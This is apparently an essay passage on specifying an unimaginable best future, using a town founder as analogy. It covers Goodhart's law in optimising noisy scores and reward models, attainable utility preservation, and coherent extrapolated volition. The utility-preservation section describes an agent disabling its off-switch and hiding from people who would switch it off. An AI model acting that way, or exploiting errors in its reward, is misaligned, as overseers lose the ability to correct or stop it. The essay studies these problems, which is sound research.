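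L. A. Paul's work on transformative experience raises a more basic doubt about whether the founder can put a value on the best town at all. Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches a person something she can learn only by having it. An agent needs a utility for every outcome to calculate expected utility. But if the value of an outcome depends on what it is like to live through it, and she cannot know that beforehand, she cannot assign it a utility.

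Pettigrew (2014), in *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory I*, replies that she can treat her own utility as one more thing she is uncertain about. His example is whether to try Vegemite. He has never eaten it, and its taste may be unlike anything he knows, so he cannot even list the possible tastes. But he can still assign probabilities to how much he would value it:

V(A) = sum over u of u × P(my utility for A is u).

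Suppose he considers utilities of −100, −50, 10, 20 and 30 equally likely. The expected utility of eating Vegemite is then −18, so he should decline if declining is worth 0. He can improve his probability estimates by listening to friends and watching their faces as they eat. He can also allow for unreliable testimony, as when parents feel pressure to say they are glad to have had children. He still has to decide which people are similar enough to him to be informative, but a doctor choosing a drug for a patient faces the same problem.

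In her reply to the post, Paul accepts that the method works formally but finds it unacceptable for choices that will shape a whole life. People normally decide whether to have a child by imagining how they would respond to being a parent. She thinks this introspection does not reduce the uncertainty in Pettigrew's formula, and that without introspection the choice is close to a coin toss. Her objection is about how people want to make such decisions, and it does not show that the expected utility is wrong.

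Pettigrew's method therefore allows the founder to put a value on towns she cannot picture, if she can refer to them in some other way. For example, she can assign a spread of utilities to "whatever the best architect of the next century proposes". But she cannot use the method to decide what to draw, and she has less evidence than the Vegemite eater, because nobody has lived in the best possible town.

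Arpaly, in *What is It Like to Have a Crappy Imagination*, traces much of the problem to a more ordinary weakness, which is that people have poor imaginations and trust them even against good testimony. An academic hears that he will get no research done in the first months after a baby arrives, and does not believe it because he can imagine working while the baby sleeps. Part of the trouble is that imagination leaves out details. Someone who grew up rich may never consider that a poor child can fail a course because her parents can't afford crayons. Another part is what Arpaly calls runaway simulation, in which people assume that others feel as they would and keep assuming it despite evidence to the contrary. For decades, Arpaly herself did not believe anyone who claimed to be full after a salad.

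The same mistake can distort predictions about one's own future in either direction. A hungry shopper buys too much food for the rest of the week, and a friend of Arpaly's who packs his lunch just after dinner packs too little. A founder who grew up during a famine might overrate a town of full granaries, while one who had never gone hungry might leave the granaries out. The gap between the best town and the town a founder pictures could therefore be larger or smaller than she thinks.

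Arpaly believes that these failings explain many of Paul's cases without appeal to a special kind of knowledge that only experience can give. She makes an exception for radically new sensations, such as seeing colour for the first time, because a person has no facts from which to work out what they would be like. A humble founder can learn something about the best futures from other people if those futures depend mainly on new combinations of familiar goods, but can do little more than assign probabilities if they depend on experiences that no human has had.

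### Whether value levels off

Moral views differ most on how much scale matters. On the views that Moorhouse and MacAskill call linear, value grows without limit in proportion to the resources that people use well. They estimate that humanity could affect about 20 billion galaxies, so on these views an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only about one 20-billionth of the value of the best feasible future. The common-sense utopia, which fits inside one solar system, would achieve far less.

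On a linear view, a near-best future requires people to use resources in nearly the best way, as well as on a large scale. Moorhouse and MacAskill think a few uses are probably far better than almost all the rest. They cite reports of ecstasy from Bertrand Russell and Dostoevsky, and a survey in which over half the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This is weak evidence about the best uses of a galaxy, and they concede that Russell and Dostoevsky were probably exaggerating. The founder's land is fixed, so she can't lose anything through scale, but she could still lose most of the possible value if the best use of a riverbank is many times better than hers.

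On a bounded view, no future can exceed some fixed amount of value. Whether the best imaginable future then comes close in value to the best possible one depends on how soon value levels off. As an illustration that is not in the essay, suppose a future with x solar systems of flourishing life has the value x/(x + k), where k is the number of solar systems at which value reaches half its limit. About 10²² stars are within reach.

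| Size at which value reaches half its limit | One solar system's share of the best feasible value |
|---|---|
| A quarter of a solar system | 0.8 |
| One solar system | 0.5 |
| 100 solar systems | 0.01 |
| A million solar systems | One millionth |

The common-sense utopia comes close to the best possible future only if value levels off early and the limit on value applies to the difference humanity makes. If the limit applies instead to the value of the whole universe, which may contain countless other civilisations, humanity's contribution is a tiny part of the total. Over such a small range, value rises almost linearly, so the utopia falls about as far short as it would on a linear view.

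The best case for such a view comes from gambles. A linear view implies that a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than the certainty of the common-sense utopia, and hardly anyone would agree. Someone who thinks the certain utopia is better even than an 80% chance of the best future, with extinction otherwise, values the utopia above 0.8, because the scale defines value by such comparisons. She can also argue that everyone in the utopia is already happy, free and able to live as they like, and that further galaxies would only add more of the same.

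However, her ranking is less decisive than it looks, because she may be reluctant to gamble with other people's lives, or may trust a vivid picture over a prize she cannot imagine. Moorhouse and MacAskill also find serious faults in views that limit how much difference humanity can make to total value. Such a view can favour one option even when another gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of total value, and a better chance of reaching some. If the view subtracts bads from goods before applying the limit, a future in which galaxies of joy exactly balance a million galaxies of misery is worthless, but adding one happy solar system makes it mostly great.

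Applying the curve to goods and bads separately avoids that second result, but a tiny proportion of bads can then remove most of a large future's value. With k at a quarter of a solar system, a civilisation spread across all 10²² stars scores almost 1 for its goods but loses 0.8 if a single star's worth of its activity is bad, which leaves about 0.2. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that mostly great futures are rare on this view too. But if the common-sense utopia's bads amount to a thousandth of a solar system, it loses only 0.004 and keeps a value of about 0.8, so a near-best future can be rare among likely futures even if somebody has already imagined it.

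The founder may not know which of these views is right. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of someone equally confident in three views, one unbounded and two bounded, which value the common-sense utopia at 0.0001, 0.8 and 0.8. The average is about 0.53, so she would lose a little under half of what was possible. But this average assumes that the difference between extinction and the best future matters equally on all three views, and they think it should count for more on the unbounded one. If it counts for ten times as much, the average falls to about 0.13.

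## Specifying by a test, and keeping options open

The founder can ask for a town she cannot picture by stating a test for it and leaving the rest to a search. She can invite anyone to submit a plan, score each plan by how good it seems to her, and have the trustee build the one with the highest score. That plan may include a glass-roofed street or something stranger.

People often know that they would value something before they know how to get it. Vogt (2026) points out in *Deliberative Imagination* that people in antiquity who dreamt of flying could not decide to fly, but could still think well of it, and that such dreams can lead to invention and engineering. Similarly, Marklund and colleagues see promise in scoring outcomes because a designer could reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it. A search can also find options that were already available. According to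 *Practical Imagination and its Limits*, a person always has far more courses of action open to her than she thinks about, and her sense of her own life story strongly influences which ones she sees.

The founder can still choose only from the plans people submit, so the search has an imagination limit, set by what all the competitors together can think of. Her own limit is now her evaluation limit, because how good the town can be depends on how well her scores pick out good plans.

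### Choosing the highest score

Suppose the true values of the plans follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The founder's score S for a plan is its true value V plus a judging error X. The error is independent of V and has the same distribution:

S = V + X.

The variance of S is 2, so its standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 3.24 on average, so the highest of 1,000 scores is about 4.58. Value and error contribute equally to the variance, so on average each makes up half of any given score. The winning plan therefore has an expected true value of about 2.29. With only 10 plans, the winner scores about 2.18 and has an expected true value of about 1.09.

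A plan with a true value of 2.29 is better than about 99% of those submitted, so the founder has gained a great deal from a judgement that is half error. She will also be disappointed, because the town will turn out half as good as its score. She could allow for this by halving every score, but that would not change the ranking.

Searching more plans brings diminishing gains. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) gives the approximate rule that the expected score of the best of N candidates grows in proportion to √(2 ln N), with real improvement and error making up fixed shares of the gain. A million plans instead of a thousand would raise the expected true value only from 2.29 to about 3.44. Better judgement can be an easier way to improve the result. If four judges with independent errors averaged their scores, the standard deviation of the error would fall to 0.5, and the best of 1,000 plans would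 have an expected true value of about 2.90. A single judge would need about 28,000 plans to do as well. But four successors who have all read the trustee's newsletter may overrate the same buildings, and averaging would not remove this shared error.

### When some errors are very large

The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern phrased Goodhart's law as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made a similar remark about monetary policy. The founder's score has become a target and has so far remained useful, but it may not stay useful if a few of her errors are far larger than the rest.

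Suppose one plan in a hundred comes with drawings so beautiful that she overrates it by an extra 20 points, whatever its merits.

| Plans submitted | Winner's true value, ordinary errors only | Winner's true value, with the beautiful drawings |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 0.77 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 1.06 |

If the founder has ten plans to choose from, probably none is beautifully drawn. With a hundred, usually at least one is, and it wins no matter how bad the town would be. With a thousand, about ten are, so the founder is in effect choosing only from those ten.

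In this example the extra error has only one size. A heavy-tailed distribution, whose tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve, has rare errors of every size, and a larger search brings in larger ones. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved what happens as the pass mark rises without limit. If the errors are independent of true value and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected true value of the plans that pass approaches the average for all plans, so in the limit a founder does no better than choosing a plan at random. If the errors have a light tail, as normal errors do, and true value has no upper limit, the expected true value of the plans that pass grows without limit.

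El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, examined what happens between those extremes. In one of their cases, true value is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the errors follow a power law, a common kind of heavy tail. As the test becomes stricter, expected true value first rises, then drops sharply, and ends where it would have been with no selection. It drops because a bad plan needs a larger error to pass than a good one, and with a power law, the larger the error a plan needs, the further it tends to overshoot the passing score. The bad plans that pass therefore tend to have higher scores than the good ones.

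Their rough rule for such cases implies that a founder whose scores have a correlation of 0.9 with true value should not narrow her choice beyond roughly the top half. To choose safely from the top 1%, she would need a correlation of 0.99995. But the rule depends on value having an upper limit. When they gave true value a heavier tail than the errors, the highest scores became an excellent guide to true value. So a hard search makes more sense for a founder who thinks a few possible towns are vastly better than all the others than for one who thinks most decent towns are about equally good.

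To see whether judges' errors are heavy-tailed in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two openly available reward models, which are learned systems that score a language model's answers in place of human judges. The scores for tens of thousands of texts, some random and some written by a language model, were mostly consistent with light tails. But Gao and colleagues had earlier found that optimising hard for such scores eventually made the answers worse. Light-tailed errors independent of quality would not have had that effect, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depended on quality.

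### Errors that depend on quality

More recent work has dropped the assumption of independence. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, let value and error be jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c. The share of a very high score that is true value is then

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

The share is one half when a = b = 1 and c = 0, as in the founder's first competition. The proof covers cases where value varies more than error does (a > b). In those cases the share is always positive, so a stricter test always yields better plans.

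But the founder, like Benjamin Franklin confronted with the 21st century, might recoil from the best plans and feel comfortable with mediocre ones. Suppose a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5. The formula for the share still holds for normal variables, and gives −0.25. Her scores are spread as widely as before, so the winner of 1,000 plans again scores about 4.58, but its expected true value is now about −1.15. She would have done better on average by choosing at random, even though none of her errors has a heavy tail.

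Errors that average zero at every level of quality can also ruin a search. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the judge makes large errors, but only about plans with true values between −1 and 1. Almost all the highest scores then go to those plans, so a stricter test cannot push the expected true value above 1. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a worse case, in which extreme errors are most common among the worst plans, and expected true value falls without limit as the test becomes stricter.

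A lighter tail isn't always safer, either. In one of Majka and El-Mhamdi's examples, large errors are associated with low true value, and the lighter the tail of the errors, the faster true value falls to its minimum. The founder therefore needs to know which kinds of plan she misjudges, as well as how badly. If she can't find out, she has reason to search less hard, or to postpone the choice until somebody can judge better.

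### Choosing a set of options

Putting off the choice means keeping several towns possible. The economist David Kreps gave the standard account of why someone might want this in "A Representation Theorem for 'Preference for Flexibility'" (1979). His agent ranks menus, sets of options from which she will choose later. If she already knew what she would want, she would value a menu exactly as much as its best item, so she would not rank a menu of a harbour and a market above both the harbour alone and the market alone. Someone who ranks the pair above each one alone has a preference for flexibility.

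Kreps required two conditions. Adding options never makes a menu worse. And if adding B to menu A brings no benefit, adding B still brings none when A has been enlarged with other options. He proved that an agent who meets both conditions ranks menus as if she had a list of tastes she might later have, and gave each menu M the value

W(M) = sum over tastes s of the highest U(x, s) among the options x in M,

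where U(x, s) is the value of option x under taste s, weighted by how much that taste counts. Many different lists can fit the same ranking.

In 1992 Kreps applied this idea to unforeseen contingencies, events that the agent cannot list in advance. The founder might pay to keep a meadow empty without being able to say what anybody would use it for. If her ranking of menus meets the conditions, she acts as if she had a list of future tastes. But she cannot get the list from the theorem, and the tastes implied by her choices may be nothing like those of her successors.

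The first condition fails when an extra option can do harm. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer (2001) modelled people who prefer a smaller menu because they expect temptation, as a dieter may prefer a restaurant that serves no dessert. The founder has a similar reason to limit her successors' options if she expects their preferences to be corrupted.

### Waiting for a taste that may be corrupted

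Suppose the founder can build either a harbour or a market on the same stretch of bank. Depending on later taste, one will be worth 10 and the other 2, and she thinks each is equally likely to be the better one. If she commits now, the expected value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6. If she waits and her successors choose correctly, the town gets 10, so the flexibility is worth 4.

Now suppose that, with probability c, corruption reverses the later taste, so that her successors choose the option that is really worth 2. Waiting then yields

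10(1 − c) + 2c = 10 − 8c,

which is more than 6 only while c is below one half. The threshold is a half because she would choose wrongly half the time herself. If she could already pick the better option with probability p, committing would be worth 2 + 8p, and waiting would be better only if c were less than 1 − p. She should wait if her successors are less likely to choose wrongly than she is now. If she is 80% sure of the harbour, their chance of error must be below 20%.

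The kind of corruption also matters. If corruption made the founder's successors choose at random instead of reversing their taste, waiting would yield 10 − 4c, which is never less than 6. But suppose the options also include a tannery worth −50, which only a corrupted successor would choose. Waiting then yields 10 − 60c, so c must be below one fifteenth for waiting to be worthwhile. The founder can avoid most of this danger by forbidding the tannery and leaving the other choice open. To estimate c, she needs some way of recognising corruption.

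### Becoming aware of new options

The founder could name the harbour and the market, but some options in year forty will be ones she never conceived of. Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø (2013) extended decision theory to agents whose awareness grows. They define a state of the world by the consequence that each available action would have. If the founder can build a harbour or a market, and each can flourish or fail, there are four states. When somebody proposes a theatre, which can also flourish or fail, each state splits in two, making eight. If she instead discovers a third possible consequence for the original two projects, such as attracting pilgrims, there are nine states, five of them entirely new.

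Karni and Vierø call their rule for revising probabilities reverse Bayesianism. When new possibilities appear, the probabilities of the old ones shrink in proportion, whereas in ordinary Bayesian learning evidence rules out some possibilities and the probabilities of the rest grow in proportion. Suppose the founder gives river trade a probability of 0.3 and no trade 0.7. When she hears of railways, she gives rail trade 0.2. River trade then falls to 0.24 and no trade to 0.56, which keeps their ratio at 3 to 7. Her utilities for the consequences she already knew also stay the same.

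Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson (2021) object that a new possibility may affect the probabilities of the old ones unequally. If railways would take their traffic mostly from boats, the founder might reasonably lower the probability of river trade to 0.1 and leave that of no trade at 0.7. The assumption of fixed utilities is also questionable, because a discovery may change what someone wants. Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues allow for this in their model of preference change. The rule also doesn't specify how much probability the founder should give railways.

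In a 2017 paper, Karni and Vierø model an agent who expects to make discoveries and assigns a probability and a utility to a consequence she cannot yet describe. A founder who expects discoveries to be mostly welcome has a reason to keep land empty for them, but if she dreads them, she has a reason to settle things now.

### Building option-keeping into a machine

A founder who cannot tell which options will matter could ask the trustee to preserve as many as possible. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) gave a learning agent an objective of this kind, which they called attainable utility preservation. They assumed that designers would correct a faulty reward function after seeing its results, and wanted the agent to avoid damage that would make the correction useless.

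The agent has a main reward R and several auxiliary rewards, each standing for some other goal it might have had. Let Q_i(s, a) be the most reward of kind i that the agent could still collect after taking action a in state s. The penalty compares the action with doing nothing, written ∅:

Penalty(s, a) = sum over i of |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|.

The agent maximises R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s), where Scale(s) is the total of the auxiliary values after doing nothing and λ sets how cautious the agent is. If the trustee's auxiliary goals are farming and boating, and draining a marsh would help farming but harm boating, both changes count against draining it.

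Turner and colleagues penalised gains in ability as well as losses because a penalty on losses alone would not discourage an agent from hiding from the people who want to switch it off. Hiding improves the agent's chances of achieving nearly every goal, so it counts as a gain.

They tested the method in small grid worlds that lasted at most 20 steps. In one, the agent had to reach its target without pushing a crate into a corner where nobody could retrieve it. The auxiliary goals were random and carried no information about what the designers wanted, but five were enough. Apparently, an agent that can achieve one goal tends to be able to achieve others. This supports the idea that the founder can keep valuable options open without naming them, although a grid world is far simpler than a town.

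The simplest version, which learned without a model of its surroundings, failed a test with an off-switch. The agent would be shut down unless it disabled the switch within two steps. Disabling it at the first step barely affected the penalty, because an agent that did nothing at that step could still disable it at the second. With the settings Turner and colleagues used, the penalty for a goal of staying on would be 1, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown would give 250. Their remedy was to compare longer sequences of actions, which requires a model that predicts the effects of those actions well.

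Choosing λ is also difficult. If it is too low, the agent accepts side effects. In these experiments, an agent with λ above 1 never reached its target, because doing so would have ended the episode and every other opportunity. The trustee would face a similar conflict, since any town uses up possibilities that the empty riverbank had. The method also preserves the agent's own ability to achieve things, so the founder's successors benefit only if they can redirect the agent. Successors with corrupted preferences could use the preserved options just as easily.

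### Preferences without complete outcomes

A trustee who always keeps his options open may never build anything. Suppose the founder values a bridge at 10 if the town ever gets one and at −10 if it never does, and does not mind which year it is built. The trustee can always delay the bridge by a year without losing any value, but if he does so every year, the town will never get one.

Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, uses a similar problem, with a button instead of a bridge, to criticise a common view that a rational agent has a utility function over complete worlds, and that a program could compute any world's utility to any desired accuracy. A program that searched an endless history for the first year with a bridge would never finish if there was no bridge. No program can compute the founder's preference in the way this view requires, even though the preference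 is easy to state.

Demski proposes that agents assign values to events instead of complete worlds, following a framework developed by Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker. An event is anything that a proposition can describe, such as "the town has a harbour". Its value must agree with the values of its more detailed versions:

U(E) = [P(E and A) × U(E and A) + P(E and not A) × U(E and not A)] / P(E).

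The founder has already valued her harbour in this way, at 30 with river trade and −10 without it. If she later thinks of floods, she can split "a harbour with trade" into a dry version worth 35, with probability 0.8, and a flooded version worth 10, with probability 0.2. The average is still 30. She can keep adding details indefinitely without reaching a complete description of the town, and she doesn't need one to value the harbour.

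For the bridge, she needs only a probability that it will ever exist. Suppose she starts with a probability of 1/2 that the trustee never builds it, 1/4 that he builds it in the first year, 1/8 in the second, and so on. The expected value is 0. After one year without a bridge, the probability of "never" rises to 2/3 and the expected value falls to about −3.3. After two years, the probability is 4/5 and the expected value is −6. An agent that calculates this for its own behaviour has a reason to build at once. But Demski concedes that when delay brings a real benefit, an agent with coherent expectations can still delay for ever, always believing that it will eventually stop delaying.

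A reviewer critical of the essay agrees that people do not value arrangements of elementary particles, but replies that a utility function can be defined over the things an agent does care about, such as human welfare. The reviewer also complains that Demski does not explain what language the events are stated in, or how observations should change the events' values.

A founder who values events doesn't have to picture a whole town, but she can value only events she has a concept of. When her successors think of a new way to divide "a harbour with trade", the values they give its versions may average 12 instead of the old 30. To make the values coherent again, somebody must change the old number or the new ones, and either change satisfies the formula equally well.

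## Leaving the specification to a later or idealised self

The founder could leave every choice, including the one between old and new valuations, to a better judge than she is now. Her instructions would then need only one sentence, such as "Build the town I would want if I knew all the relevant facts and had thought about them for long enough."

The judge could be real, such as the founder's successors after a century of study and debate. Or the judge could be hypothetical, an improved version of the founder who never exists, and the trustee has to work out what she would want. Either way, the founder has to choose a judge and accept the verdict, but she no longer has to picture the best town or even recognise it when she sees it.

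### Ideal advisers

Philosophers developed this method to define what is good for a person. People are often mistaken about the facts and so want things that would be bad for them, like someone who reaches for a glass of petrol thinking it is gin. Full-information theories therefore define a person's good by what she would want if she were fully informed.

Richard Brandt (1979) proposed testing each desire separately. The person brings the relevant facts to mind vividly and repeatedly, and the desire is rational if it survives. Suppose a successor wants a high wall around the town because his grandfather told him stories about raiders. If the wish fades after he dwells on the fact that nobody has raided the valley for ninety years, it was not rational by this test.

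Peter Railton (1986) instead imagined a person advised by a version of herself with complete and vivid knowledge of her and her circumstances, and asked what this adviser would want the actual person to want. The adviser's own wants may not suit the actual person. An uneducated labourer might love proving theorems if he had learned mathematics, but that doesn't make proving theorems good for him as he is. In Railton's example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk. His adviser knows that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse, and would want him to want clear fluids.

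David Lewis (1989) held that to value something is to desire to desire it, so an addict can crave a drug without valuing it. On his account, something is a value if people would desire to desire it once they had imagined it as fully as possible. The founder cannot imagine a future so fully, but only a hypothetical person has to.

Loeb (1995) traces the appeal of full-information theories to two intuitions, roughly that a person's good should be able to motivate her and that she should know what she is choosing between. He still argues that philosophers should reject these theories, partly because he doubts that any single theory can accommodate both intuitions.

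### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, applied the idea to the goal of a very powerful AI system. In his simplest example, a man called Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but Yudkowsky says his volition is box B, because that is what he would choose if he knew the facts. The proposed system would answer much harder questions in the same way, on behalf of everyone alive:

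1. Model each person's mind in as much detail as the prediction requires.
2. Work out what each person would want with more knowledge, more and better thinking, and more of the character that she wishes she had, after growing up further in the company of others.
3. Estimate how far to trust each result.
4. Combine the results, giving strong and clear wishes more weight than weak and confused ones, and keep options open where the predictions diverge.
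5. Ask what procedure people would want in place of this one, and adopt it.

Yudkowsky uses three measures in the third step. Spread is how unpredictable a person's extrapolated wishes are. Muddle is how much those wishes conflict, as when she would complain whether or not she got a banana. Distance is how hard it would be to explain those wishes to her present self. At a short distance she would readily agree with them, at a medium distance she would need extended education and argument first, and at a long distance she would find them incomprehensible.

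Yudkowsky wanted the system to need much stronger evidence to make something happen than to prevent it. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today can understand. That would be a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes, but a poor reason to fill people's lives with them. While still writing the paper, he became less sure that such rules belonged in the starting procedure, because they might make the procedure too hard to replace. If people's wishes proved too chaotic to predict, he wanted the system to stop safely instead of guessing.

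The founder would have to let the system model her mind and accept results that might disgust her. Yudkowsky says that even most American abolitionists of 1800 would have recoiled from interracial marriage. He was therefore wary of giving people today a veto over the future, but he allowed that a "Last Judge", chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, might inspect the outcome and answer only yes or no. Arbital's later summary, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, reserves the proposal for people who are extremely confident that they can give an advanced system a complicated goal.

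### A goal defined by a long deliberation

In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a goal precise enough to state mathematically. "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for specifying a goal through a procedure for finding it. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, a critical blog post, describes the proposal in two steps. The designer makes a mathematical model of one human brain, then specifies an environment in which that brain will spend centuries reflecting on what is good. The goal, U, is whatever utility function the brain produces. Christiano's *Indirect decision theory* gives a shorter version, which defines U(w) as his own judgement of a world w after an idealised process of reflection.

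The definition is exact even if nobody carries out the deliberation. The blog post compares U to the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which is easy to define but far too large to count. Mathematicians can still estimate that number using the prime number theorem, which implies that about one in every 8.8 × 10²⁹ numbers below the limit is prime. The hope is that a capable AI system could estimate U in a similar way. Christiano claimed that, as far as he knew, his formalisation was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if a system pursued it without restrictions. He did not think it was an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

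This procedure would require the founder to provide enough information to identify her brain, design surroundings in which a mind could think well for centuries, and trust the result. Unlike Yudkowsky's procedure, it makes the whole outcome depend on one person's reflection, unless that person decides to consult others.

Both proposals use a short pointer to judgements that nobody has yet made. Marklund and colleagues' bound on the length of a safe specification assumes that the system learns about the designer's values only from her message. With a pointer, the system can learn the rest by studying the designer herself. The idealised founder can judge the glass-roofed street, as well as things that nobody alive has thought of. The gain could be very large if the best imaginable future falls far short of the best possible one.

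The town is still limited by how much the improved judge can conceive of and evaluate, and by how well the trustee can predict her verdict. His prediction is also a proxy for that verdict, so a hard search for the option with the best predicted verdict may exploit errors in the prediction.

### One mind and many lives

A fully informed adviser would have to know what every possible life is like. In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, Rosati (1995) begins with choices between a secular and a religious life, or between a life in the arts and one in business. She asks how anyone can compare the loves, hates, pains and pleasures they would have as the different people they might become.

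David Sobel argued in 1994 that no single person could know all these lives first-hand. What a life is like may depend on not having known the alternatives. An adviser who has lived in the capital cannot experience a fishing village as it seems to somebody who has never left it. If she lives the lives one after another, the earlier ones will affect how she experiences the later ones. She could forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end, but she might then be unable to take them all in.

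Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's further objection that the limitations these theories remove are fundamental in shaping people's capacity to value things. For example, a founder who never tired might see no point in a bench. Murphy compares this objection with the criticism that the people in John Rawls's imaginary social contract are too abstract because they lack the particular circumstances that make decisions possible.

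These objections are most serious for a theory that defines the good as whatever a fully informed person would want. If there could be no such person, nothing fits the definition. The objections matter less to a founder who needs only a better judge than she is now. Copies of her could each live in a different kind of town and report to a panel. The panel would rely on testimony, like Pettigrew deciding whether to try Vegemite, and would still need a way to weigh one copy's enthusiasm against another's.

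### Paths that end in different places

The order in which someone reflects on ideas may affect the conclusions they reach. In a 2021 essay on idealised values, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the example of someone who meets an admirer of the Stoics, moves away with her, reads Seneca and makes libertarian friends. Even an idealised self that eventually read every book might hold different values depending on which books it read first. A participant in an online discussion of Yudkowsky's work objected that even a person's mood on hearing an argument could affect which later arguments she trusted.

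A simple model, not taken from these works, illustrates the problem. The founder is weighing liberty against safety and starts with one accepted argument for each. She then accepts new arguments one at a time, and the probability that each one favours liberty equals liberty's current share of the arguments she has accepted. This share always settles, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 1. Two identical copies of her settle a third of the range apart on average. If she instead starts with fifty accepted arguments on each side, about 95% of copies settle between 0.40 and 0.60.

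Now suppose that one argument in ten, on average, affects her in a way that doesn't depend on her existing view, and has an 80% chance of favouring liberty. All the copies will then approach a share of 0.8, but very slowly, because the total number of arguments must grow about a thousandfold to halve the difference between the copies. So the order of reflection matters less if the founder has already settled most of what she values, or if something besides her own earlier conclusions guides her.

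Yudkowsky accepts that different reasonable starting procedures may lead to different results, and would be content with any result that made a good place to live. If a person's future wishes depend on decisions she has not yet made, his procedure waits for her to make them. Carlsmith points out that idealised selves who disagree about a great deal may still reject many of the same things. For example, none of the selves he could plausibly become would want him to devote his resources to eating bricks.

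Participants in online discussions of Yudkowsky's proposal have suggested other replies. One participant would hold a group of honest, careful deliberations and accept the result of one chosen at random, even if they reached different conclusions. Another would give the idealised judges only moderately superhuman resources, because a little improvement may lead everyone in roughly the same direction even if unlimited improvement does not. But these judges would miss some of what the best judge could see.

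### Choosing the improvement

Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would do the same to him. After reading it, his idealised self would think it had revealed a better way to live, but he now thinks it would brainwash him. To define his idealised values, he therefore has to decide whether his idealised self has read the novel.

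Including all information is a neutral rule, but it would not by itself resolve a conflict between two things he values for their own sake, or determine whether he judges better when calm or when moved. If a value existed independently of his response, he could choose the conditions in which he would detect it most reliably. *Against Utilitarianism*, a forum commentary on Sobel's paper, quotes a passage explaining that most of these theorists cannot use that method because they think the idealised response makes something valuable, so there is no independent value to detect.

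Carlsmith could instead choose the kind of reflection he already favours. But he may have conflicting views about how to reflect, and this rule would protect those views from criticism. Someone who trusts a method of reasoning may change his mind about it if it leads to the conclusion that he should give up his friends. Asking the idealised self to choose the improvement is circular, and almost any process can produce a self that approves of it, since people who have been brainwashed are often grateful for it. Carlsmith also sees no natural place to stop checking. If ten copies of him reflect for a thousand years, he can ask why there aren't a hundred copies, or another group to check their work.

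Yudkowsky replies that the process has to start somewhere, and that an adequate first procedure can find a better one. To choose the first procedure, he asks what advice he would give to terrorists who were writing a superintelligence's goal and sincerely feared making a mistake. They would ignore any advice that relied on his values, so he could only recommend something general, such as learning more, thinking for longer and including everyone. He then applies the same advice to himself. This argument is a good reason to prefer procedures that opponents could accept, but it doesn't settle how long to reflect, in what order, or how to combine the results.

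### When the adviser becomes a stranger

A fully informed adviser might be nothing like the person she advises. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Its ideal world is full of light bouncing among tiny mirrored machines, which run computations he has no concepts to describe. It tells him that choosing a world of happy puppies would be a terrible mistake. He would agree if he went through the process that created this being, but he still has to decide whether to trust that process.

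Sobel suggested that an adviser used to far richer lives might even see the actual person's life as comparable to life with severe brain damage, and think that person better off dead. Murphy reports that Rosati doubted such an adviser's desires would have any authority over the actual person. Railton's version avoids part of the problem, because the adviser considers what the actual person should want. But that person may still be unable to understand the adviser's reasons.

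The founder could limit the adviser to changes she would accept after a reasonable amount of explanation. That would make the adviser easier to trust but also rule out some of the towns she needed the adviser to find.

Carlsmith concludes that idealised values cannot settle the matter for the agent. What she would value after a certain process is one more fact about her, and she has to choose how to respond to it. A friend of Carlsmith's was distressed that his idealised self might resemble Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain. Carlsmith thinks the friend was free to reject that self and the process that produced it. Carlsmith also imagines someone who already has full information and believes she should do whatever she would do with full information. The rule gives her no guidance, so she has to create her values by choosing instead of discovering them.

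He would still consult idealised selves as advisers, but he would trust them less as they became harder to understand. Yudkowsky similarly says that his procedure would have no moral authority and that nobody would be obliged to agree with its results.

The founder could accept this argument and still leave some decisions to an idealised judge, which may choose better than she would today even if its verdict is not correct by definition. One reader of Carlsmith's essay observed that reflection is most useful to people who are unsure of their values, while those with firm convictions risk giving them up for the result of a somewhat arbitrary process. The founder could therefore leave the layout of the town to a later judge but forbid child labour herself.

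### Whether reflecting people would agree

One person's idealised values may not be enough when the choice is left to a town's many successors or to humanity's billions of people. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought and in the same series as *No Easy Eutopia*, examines whether most people with power would come to an accurate view of what makes the future good and be motivated to act on it. Forethought thinks this is unlikely even under reasonably good conditions.

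Present agreement is weak evidence of later agreement, because it may end once people have plenty of the things that serve almost any aim, as may the agreement among theories of well-being. People have also done little moral reflection so far. Forethought compares them to walkers who set out from the same spot in slightly different directions. They are still close together after ten metres, but will be far apart after a hundred miles.

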